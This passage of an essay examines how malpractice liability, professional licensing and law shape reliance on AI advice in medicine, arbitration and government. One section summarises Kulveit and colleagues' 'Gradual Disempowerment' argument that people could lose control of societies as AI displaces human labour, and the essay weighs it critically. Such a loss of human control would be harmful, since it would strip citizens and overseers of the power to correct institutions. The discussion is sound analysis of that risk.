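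In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 with 1,202 Americans, 1,358 Germans and 248 doctors at German university hospitals. German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts, so doctors' opinions matter more there than the public's. The table shows the average ratings, where a higher number means less blame.

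| What the doctor gave | Americans, 2020 | Americans, 2023 | German public | German doctors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual dose, as the AI advised | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Usual dose, against the AI's advice | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| High dose, as the AI advised | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| High dose, against the AI's advice | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

In 2020, participants rated a doctor 1.22 points higher when the AI agreed with the dose, whichever dose it was, but only 0.68 points higher when the dose was the usual one. They rated a doctor who gave five times the normal amount because an AI recommended it higher than one who gave the normal amount against the AI's advice. If they had cared only about usual care, the top two rows would be equal and the bottom two would be lower.

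By 2023 the American figures had shrunk to 0.42 and 0.29, and the ratings for following and rejecting unusual advice were too close to tell apart. Among the German public, the AI's support hardly helped a doctor who gave the high dose. Less surprisingly, people in every group were harder on a doctor who rejected advice to give usual care than on one who followed it.

Tacconelli and colleagues conclude that malpractice law needn't discourage doctors from using AI. That seems fair as a conclusion about public attitudes, but both experiments used the same short story, and participants heard no expert witnesses and didn't discuss the case with other jurors. They also knew that the patient had been harmed, so when the doctor had rejected the AI's advice, they could easily conclude that the AI had been right, which the doctor couldn't have known at the time.

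### Mock jurors and a missed diagnosis

2 Minute Medicine's *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence* (2025) summarizes a study by Michael Bernstein and colleagues (2025). About 1,300 people read about a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or lung cancer, and decided whether the radiologist had met the duty of care. For the brain bleed, 72.9% sided with the patient when an AI had flagged the bleed and the radiologist had dismissed the flag, compared with 50.0% when the AI had missed it too and 56.3% when the radiologist had worked without AI. The difference between the last two figures could be due to chance. For lung cancer, 78.7% sided with the patient when the AI had flagged the cancer and 65.2% when it had missed it.

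The AI's agreement therefore gave the radiologist little protection, though its disagreement hurt her case considerably. Participants were more lenient when they were told the AI's error rates. When the AI had also missed the bleed, telling them how rarely a scan it cleared turned out to show one reduced the share siding with the patient to 34.0%. They presumably reasoned that a scan must have been difficult if such a reliable program misread it. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) quotes Bernstein as saying that the error rates made the mock jurors "more radiologist friendly".

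A radiologist can also reduce the blame by changing when she looks at the scan. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* describes an experiment in which 282 people read about a radiologist who missed a 50-year-old emergency patient's brain bleed, although an AI had flagged it. In one version she looked at the scan once, after the AI's result, and in the other she looked both before and after it. Penn State Health News' *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* (2026) reports that nearly 75% found a breach of duty in the first version and 53% in the second.

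Looking first also helps her weigh the AI's answer, so the legal incentive is good in this respect. But a second reading takes time, and even then more than half of the participants blamed the radiologist. One of the researchers told Penn State Health News that radiologists are under pressure to go along with AI because they have too much to lose by contradicting it.

### A worked example

Suppose that when a doctor and an AI disagree about treatment, the AI is right 70% of the time. The doctor wants to give usual care, and the AI recommends something else. All the figures here are invented. If she follows the AI and it is wrong, the lawsuit, the worry and the damage to her reputation cost her 100. If she gives usual care and that is wrong, she has a good defence, so it costs her only 20. Her expected costs are

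following the AI: 30% × 100 = 30

overriding it: 70% × 20 = 14

The doctor is better off overriding the AI, even though the AI is the better judge. If she overrode it in 100 such disagreements, 70 patients would get the wrong treatment instead of 30.

Now suppose that juries become harsher towards doctors who override an AI. If each mistaken override costs her more than about 43, overriding costs her more than 30 on average and she follows the AI instead. More generally, let F be the cost to her of an error after following the AI and R the cost of an error after overriding it. She gains by following the AI when it is right in more than this share of disagreements:

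F / (F + R)

With costs of 100 and 20, the AI would have to be right 83% of the time. With equal costs, it would only have to be right more than half the time, which is also the threshold patients would want if both kinds of error did equal harm.

The risk of blame can also push doctors to follow the AI. A radiologist who follows a false alarm orders an unnecessary scan, and patients rarely sue over that. If missing a bleed that the AI flagged is 50 times as bad for her as following a false alarm, she does best to act on any flag with more than about a 2% chance of being right. Michael Froomkin, Ian Kerr and Joelle Pineau warned in 2019 that malpractice law could eventually push doctors to rely on machines too much. To protect herself, the same doctor might therefore ignore an AI's unusual prescriptions and accept almost all of its alarms.

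Real incentives are probably weaker than those in the example, because insurers pay most malpractice awards, most claims never reach a jury, and doctors usually care whether their patients recover. Many doctors have only a vague idea of what a court would decide, so their beliefs about the law may influence them more than the law does.

### The American Medical Association's proposals

The AMA published a brief on liability for clinical AI on October 29, 2026. It would assign responsibility according to each party's authority, information and ability to prevent harm, as Nonalgorithmic explains. Developers would answer for what they design, hospitals for where and how they use it, and doctors for the clinical judgment they can "meaningfully exercise". *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the brief also criticizes indemnification clauses,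 contract terms that can make a customer cover the vendor's losses. The AMA argues that doctors shouldn't have to stand between AI and patients when much of its development and use is outside their control, according to *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026).

This largely turns Elish's complaint into a legal rule, and it has the same merit. An AI may recommend a plausible treatment based on an outdated diagnosis or incomplete lab results, and a doctor who can't check what went into the recommendation can't reasonably answer for it. It is hard to decide which judgments a doctor could meaningfully have made. A court would probably have to look at how long she had, what the system showed her and whether her employer let her disagree with it.

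In November the AMA went further and called for state and federal laws to protect doctors from liability when an AI product injures a patient even though the doctor used it as intended, according to Bettelheim. AI companies would have to carry insurance and disclose their products' limits, and a hospital or insurer that required doctors to use a product would be responsible for the harm its errors caused. The AMA has for years opposed holding doctors liable when they are required to use a product, Nashville Medical News reported. Hospitals generally agree that developers should be responsible for monitoring AI, but they presumably don't agree that hospitals should pay for harm caused by the products they require.

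The November proposal could change how doctors treat advice far more than the October brief would. The table applies the formula above to several arrangements, again with invented costs.

| Arrangement | Cost of an error after following the AI | Cost of an error after overriding it | The doctor gains by following an AI that is right in more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual care protects the doctor | 100 | 20 | 83% of disagreements |
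| The maker pays half when its advice was wrong | 50 | 20 | 71% |
| Either error costs the doctor the same | 20 | 20 | 50% |
| The law protects only a doctor who follows the AI | 0 | 20 | 0% |

If "used as intended" means that the doctor followed the recommendation, the AMA's law would resemble the last row. She would have a legal reason to accept even advice she thought was wrong, and patients would lose the benefit of her judgment. A legislature could avoid this by protecting a careful doctor whether she accepted or rejected the advice. The law should also leave her responsible for errors she had the time and information to catch.

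### Making the manufacturer pay

Another approach makes liability depend on whether the AI acts alone. *Ethical and practical challenges of generative AI in healthcare and proposed solutions* reports Michael Abràmoff and colleagues' view that the maker should be liable when a clinician properly uses an autonomous system, and the clinician when she uses AI only as an aid. The company Abràmoff founded already accepts liability for IDx-DR, its autonomous eye test. The Cicero Institute's model act similarly makes the company liable for its AI's decisions and protects the company's medical director from automatic liability.

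With a fully autonomous system, no doctor has to choose between the AI's answer and her own, so whoever decides to use the system also decides whether to defer to it. The maker has a strong reason to limit the task and refer uncertain patients elsewhere. The rule also gives companies a reason not to sell autonomous systems. A company could sell nearly the same software as an aid, have a doctor click "approve" and leave her with the liability. To prevent this, courts would have to ask how much the doctor really decided, much as the European court did with SCHUFA's credit scores.

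### No-fault compensation

Under a no-fault scheme, a public fund or insurer pays injured patients without first deciding who was to blame. New Zealand has one for treatment injuries. Norway's system, which lets patients claim without suing a particular doctor, has some of the same advantages. Søren Holm, Catherine Stanton and Benjamin Bartlett (2021) argued that AI strengthens the case for such schemes, because patients may find it very hard to prove whether a doctor, a hospital or software was at fault.

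A no-fault scheme would remove most of the legal risk of either kind of error, so a doctor could choose whichever answer she thought more likely to be right. It would also close the financial part of the responsibility gap. But it would remove some of the pressure to be careful, which regulators would have to replace through inspections and discipline. The fund could also charge AI companies more if their products injured more people, since a flat fee would give careful companies no advantage over careless ones.

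### The European Union's product liability rules

The European Union is making claims against manufacturers easier. Its revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, covers products put on the market after December 9, 2026, and expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. A patient must show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but doesn't have to show that the maker was careless. Courts can order the maker to disclose evidence. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, they can also presume that the product was defective or that the defect caused the harm, provided the patient shows that this is likely.

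Under the directive's preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes, which is close to a direct answer to Matthias. A gap could remain, because member states may exempt the manufacturer if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time.

If a doctor also made a mistake, the maker still owes the patient just as much, though it may be able to recover some of the money from the doctor afterwards. The directive leaves claims against doctors to national law. The European Commission also proposed rules to help people sue careless users of AI, which could have included hospitals, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025.

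This probably makes following AI somewhat safer for European doctors, because a patient injured by bad advice can now pursue a company with more money. A doctor who wrongly overrides good advice gets no such help, since the product wasn't defective and she is the obvious person to sue. If the maker ended up paying half, as in the table, a doctor would still override an AI that was right in 70% of disagreements, but a slightly better AI or a slightly larger payment from the maker would change her mind.

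## What the record predicts about institutions relying on AI advice

How much an institution lets a machine do might depend partly on who pays for mistakes, whether anyone can check the machine's results quickly, whether the task has clear limits, and whether the people who now do the work would lose income.

| Case | Quick to check | Bounded task | Solvent party accepts liability | Incumbents lose income | What the machine got |
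|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess titles | Yes | Yes | Not needed | Only if it wins prizes | Ratings and a master's certificate in the 1980s, nothing now |
| Checkers | Yes | Yes | Not needed | Hardly | A separate man-machine world title |
| Go | Yes | Yes | Not needed | No | An honorary top rank |
| Medical licences | No | No | Proposed | Yes | Nothing |
| Mammography | No, missed cancers take months or years to appear | Yes | Rarely | Yes, if it reads alone | An advisory role, and in Europe a certificate to report normal scans |
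| Diabetic eye screening | Yes, against graded images | Yes | Yes | Little | Permission to give results alone, and Medicare payment |
| Utah prescribing | Partly | Yes | Yes | Little so far | Staged permission, still with sign-off |
| Legal practice | Rarely | No | Sometimes | Yes | Little in most US states; in England, authorisation for a firm |
| Line calling | Yes | Yes | The organiser answers | Yes | The final decision |
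| Machine-checked proofs | Yes | Yes | Not needed | No | Reliance without a title |

Recognition is most closely associated with having a bounded task. All eight machines with bounded tasks received some recognition, though an honorary certificate is worth much less than the power to decide a point at Wimbledon. Being able to check a machine's answers quickly also matters, but mammography is an exception. Europe has begun to let a program report normal scans, even though the cancers it misses take a long time to appear.

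Whether incumbents lose income may matter less than whether they have a say in the decision. Line judges didn't write Wimbledon's rules and couldn't prevent cameras from replacing them, whereas doctors sit on medical boards and court judges are lawyers.

Ten cases can't settle this. Four yes-or-no conditions have 16 possible combinations, and most of them don't occur here. The conditions also tend to occur together, because a narrow task is usually easier to check and to insure. The cases are also hand-picked, and they are well known because somebody argued about them or because the machine did something new. Some of the entries are debatable. For example, a doctor can see in minutes that a prescription renewal looks sensible, but a side effect may take months to show. The 40 or so pilot proposals Utah has received would be a fairer sample, as long as researchers counted the refusals.

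### What each view predicts as AI improves

Most of the machines in the table do one thing. The five explanations lead to different predictions about a system that can do most of a professional's job.

| View | As AI becomes broadly capable |
|---|---|
| Titles are for human competitors | Contests stay human however strong the programs get, but professions have no such reason to exclude them |
| An expert must be answerable | Companies that accept liability and open their records get permission for more tasks |
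| A high score is not the whole job | Permission widens as trials cover more of the job, and could eventually cover all of it |
| Professions protect their territory | Professionals welcome AI that works for them and fight AI that sells to their clients, harder as it gets better |
| People distrust machines | Acceptance depends more on familiarity and on publicised mistakes than on average accuracy |

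Suppose a large randomised trial tests a medical AI on the whole job, and its patients die less often than doctors' patients. A regulator who worried only about untested parts of the job would now approve it. One who cared about accountability would still want insurance, open records and someone to question. If the company provided all of that and doctors' organisations fought harder than before, they would probably be protecting their members' work from competition, especially if they dropped their objections once the company sold the same system to doctors. Patients who distrusted the AI would avoid it even though the law allowed it, or abandon it after one well-publicised death.

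The views are harder to tell apart in cases where machines already have permission. The diabetic eye test does a narrow task, a company accepts liability for it, and few specialists lose by it, so three of the views would have predicted its success.

### The AI arbitrator

In arbitration, the parties to a dispute agree to accept a private arbitrator's decision instead of going to court. In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association (AAA), a large nonprofit provider, launched an "AI arbitrator" for two-party construction disputes that need no live witnesses. The system learned from the AAA's past construction awards, according to the launch announcement. Sinnott, a lawyer at the firm Gowling WLG, writes that no major arbitration body had previously let parties choose an AI arbitrator.

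Both parties must agree to use the American Arbitration Association's AI Arbitrator. They submit their documents and correct the AI's summaries of their claims. The AI then analyses the issues and drafts an award, which a human arbitrator revises and issues. The association promises in *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator* that "the decision—and accountability—stays human". Despite its name, the system is therefore assistive AI with sign-off by a human arbitrator.

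The answerability view seems to fit arbitration, although arbitrators answer for rather little. American arbitrators are generally immune from lawsuits over their decisions, and courts rarely overturn an award for errors of fact or law alone. A losing party can still complain that the arbitrator didn't really decide the case. Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* describes *LaPaglia v. Valve* as the first court case over whether an arbitrator who drafts with AI has outsourced his role. Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* reports that a Canadian court has set aside an award for relying too much on AI. It also raises the question of how anyone could detect such reliance if the AI made no obvious errors.

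Comparing the AI's draft with the final award would help, but the parties never see the draft, according to the association's product page, *AI Arbitrator*. Only the association would know if 50 awards in a row matched their drafts almost word for word.

The territorial view fits this case quite well, because the AI works under arbitrators instead of competing with them, and the association expects faster cases to bring arbitrators more work. The AI is limited to disputes decided on documents, so nobody has to judge whether a witness is lying. That limit also fits the view that the job involves more than a score measures. But the association plans to expand into other industries and higher-value claims, where judging witnesses will be harder to avoid.

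Few parties seem to have wanted the AI arbitrator at first. It had not produced an award by March 2026, according to *The AI Arbitrator* (2026), an article by the law firm Quinn Emanuel. Distrust could explain this, but a company that owes money may also not want a faster process once a dispute has started. The American Arbitration Association's *Trust in Legal AI Grows with Experience* (2026) reports that arbitration professionals who regularly use AI trust it more than those who don't. Using AI may have increased their trust, or they may use it because they already trusted it.

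The association's claims about speed need similar caution. Before the launch, it advertised that cases would be 20% to 25% faster, so the figure came from testing. It has also said that cases would take 30 to 45 days instead of 60 to 75, which would be 40% to 50% faster.

### Albania's AI minister

The AI arbitrator got work without much of a title, whereas Albania gave a title to a program with no record of judging contracts. In September 2025 its prime minister, Edi Rama, presented the program, Diella, as a minister who would rid public contracts of corruption. Diella had begun as a chatbot that answered citizens' questions about government services, which a state agency built with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI (Pérez, 2026, *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción*).

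Thirty-nine opposition members of parliament asked Albania's Constitutional Court to annul the parts of the presidential decrees about Diella. A majority of the court refused in October 2026 and said that using AI cannot create or transfer public powers or replace anyone's accountability, according to Albanian Daily News' *Albania’s Constitutional Court Rejects Opposition Bid to Overturn ‘Diella’ Appointment* (2026).

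The court rejected the request to repeal the decrees on the AI minister, but it did not treat Diella as a minister. Zëri's *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026) reports the reasoning the court published in November. The court held that Diella is a program with no legal capacity, so the rules on who may be a minister don't apply to it. It regarded Diella as an instrument for processing data about public contracts and found that the decrees had legal effects only for the prime minister. Two judges dissented and would have struck the provisions down.

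Diella held the title of minister well before the work began. In October 2026 a minister was still promising that AI would enter public procurement that autumn, according to Abc News' *Fondet do gjurmohen nga tenderi te fiskalizimi*. Koha Jonë's *Rama prezanton sistemin e ri të prokurimeve* (2026) reports that in November Rama presented a new purchasing system in which AI will analyse risks. By then the agency that developed Diella was under investigation over alleged bid-rigging, according to ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026). Investigators haven't shown that the program did anything wrong, but even a program that works properly is not much protection if the people who run it are dishonest.

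The five explanations don't help much here, because they explain why institutions refuse titles. Rama's offer did appeal to distrust, but it was distrust of officials. People who wouldn't choose a program over a good doctor might well choose one over an official they expect to take bribes.

### Laws against AI personhood

Some American states have ruled out one kind of standing for AI in advance. Idaho in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024 passed laws that deny AI legal personhood, the capacity to own property, make contracts and sue or be sued. Utah's law also covers bodies of water, plants and the weather, partly because legislators worried about campaigns to give rights to nature. An Ohio bill from 2025 would also bar AI systems from marrying or running companies, and would make their owners or developers responsible for harm.

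Laws that deny AI personhood do less to keep AI out of professional work than they might seem to. Utah has such a law and also runs the country's best-known trials of AI prescribing, which it can do because the company signs the agreement and carries the insurance. In 2017 the European Parliament suggested considering a status of "electronic person" for advanced robots, so that a robot could be liable for the damage it caused. Critics replied that manufacturers could then avoid liability by leaving it with a robot that had no money. In that respect, a ban on AI personhood helps to keep somebody answerable for the damage.

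The bans on AI legal personhood are weak evidence for any of the explanations. Nobody lost much from them, since no AI was about to become a legal person, and they would apply to a program however well it performed.

### Permissive and restrictive states

State laws on AI in healthcare have more practical effect. State legislators introduced more than 280 such bills in the first half of 2026, and by the end of July governors had signed 33 into law in 22 states, according to figures Tanner cites from the consultancy Manatt Health. There is no comprehensive federal law.

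Utah is the clearest example of a permissive state, because it suspends its own rules for companies that accept supervision. Illinois is among the most restrictive. In August 2025 it banned AI from providing therapy or making treatment decisions in mental health, though therapists may use it for administrative work. Nevada had passed a similar ban two months earlier. Texas is in between. It lets doctors use AI in diagnosis if they review its output and tell patients they are using it.

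Differences in performance can't easily explain this split, since companies can offer the same software in Illinois and Utah. The tasks do differ, and a chatbot that mishandles a suicidal patient can do more harm than one that renews a blood-pressure drug. But when Illinois officials announced their ban, they said it would protect both patients and the jobs of mental health workers. Regulators seldom admit the second aim so openly, and the officials' statement is good evidence that protecting the profession from competition played some part.

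Brian Anderson, head of the industry group Coalition for Health AI, told Tanner that companies facing 50 sets of rules may decide that smaller states are "not worth it". If so, some rural states with too few doctors could be among the last to get the services meant to make up for the shortage.

### Influence without a grant

The view that machines already hold authority suggests that laws and titles are the wrong place to look for it. Jan Kulveit and colleagues (2025) develop a much more worrying version of this idea in *Gradual Disempowerment*, arguing that people could lose control of their societies without any AI seizing power or anyone deciding to hand it over.

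They argue that economies, governments and cultures have served people tolerably well partly because they needed people. Employers need workers, and governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. If AI can do nearly all of this work more cheaply, institutions that keep using people will fall behind those that don't. Each replacement may be sensible by itself, but a government that gets its revenue from AI companies has less reason to listen to its citizens, as is already true of some governments with large oil revenues.

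Kulveit and colleagues add that these systems affect each other. Companies that depend little on people can lobby for laws that suit them, and AI that produces most news and entertainment can change what voters want. People might then be unable to use politics to correct the economy, or the reverse. Kulveit and colleagues think the result could be permanent and count it as an existential catastrophe.

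Two cases in the record look like early steps in this direction. The German credit agency SCHUFA had no authority to refuse loans, but its scores often determined whether applicants got them. Cigna's doctors formally decided claims, but they signed off on refusals in 1.2 seconds. No institution gave a machine a title or a licence in either case.

But these examples support only the first half of the argument, because an institution that follows a machine's advice may still be able to stop. The European court limited SCHUFA's power, and several states have restricted how insurers refuse claims. Kulveit and colleagues argue mainly from incentives and history, and they don't measure how quickly influence is shifting. Their conclusion depends on whether institutions can still reverse course, and the record on that is mixed. Medicare stopped paying extra for computer-aided mammography, but it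 took 17 years, even though plenty of radiologists could still read mammograms without it.

### Gatekeeping and the cost of delay

Someone who accepts the argument might see licensing as a useful brake. Laws that require a doctor or lawyer keep people necessary, which Kulveit argues gives them influence. A profession can also object in an organised way, as Utah's medical board did, and it keeps training people who could do the work if the machines failed. Licensing has these effects even when the motive for it is self-interest.

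However, the brake works only where a profession controls the work. Nobody needs a licence to rank job applicants or decide what a news feed shows. The brake may also weaken within a profession, because a doctor who approves everything the AI recommends keeps her post and salary but no longer makes the decisions.

Delay does the most harm to people who have no expert to turn to. More than 70 million Americans live in areas that the federal government considers short of primary care doctors. A 2025 survey by the staffing company AMN Healthcare found that new patients in 15 large cities waited an average of 31 days for an appointment. Poorer Americans get little or no legal help with most of their serious civil problems. For these people, whether a program is better than no help matters more than whether it is as good as a doctor or lawyer.

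An invented example shows what is at stake. Suppose a million people have no doctor, and an AI service would prevent serious harm to 30 in every 1,000 of them each year. If the service is safe, it will seriously harm 5 in 1,000, so every year of waiting costs 25,000 people. If it is unsafe, it will harm 40 in 1,000, and every year of use costs 10,000. Regulators can either allow it now or spend a year testing it first. If they would notice the harm within a year, allowing it now is better unless the chance that it is unsafe exceeds

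25,000 / (25,000 + 10,000) = 71%

If they took three years to notice that a service was unsafe, it would harm 30,000 people, and the threshold would fall to 45%. So the case for waiting is weaker when results are quick to check, which is also when institutions have been most willing to let machines act.

The benefit may be much smaller than in this example. In the British experiment by Andrew Bean and colleagues, language models helped people no more than their usual sources did, and delaying a service that helps nobody does no harm. But refusing to license a service doesn't stop its would-be patients from using AI. Many will ask a general chatbot instead, with no physician checking even a sample of the answers and no insurer to pay if one is wrong.
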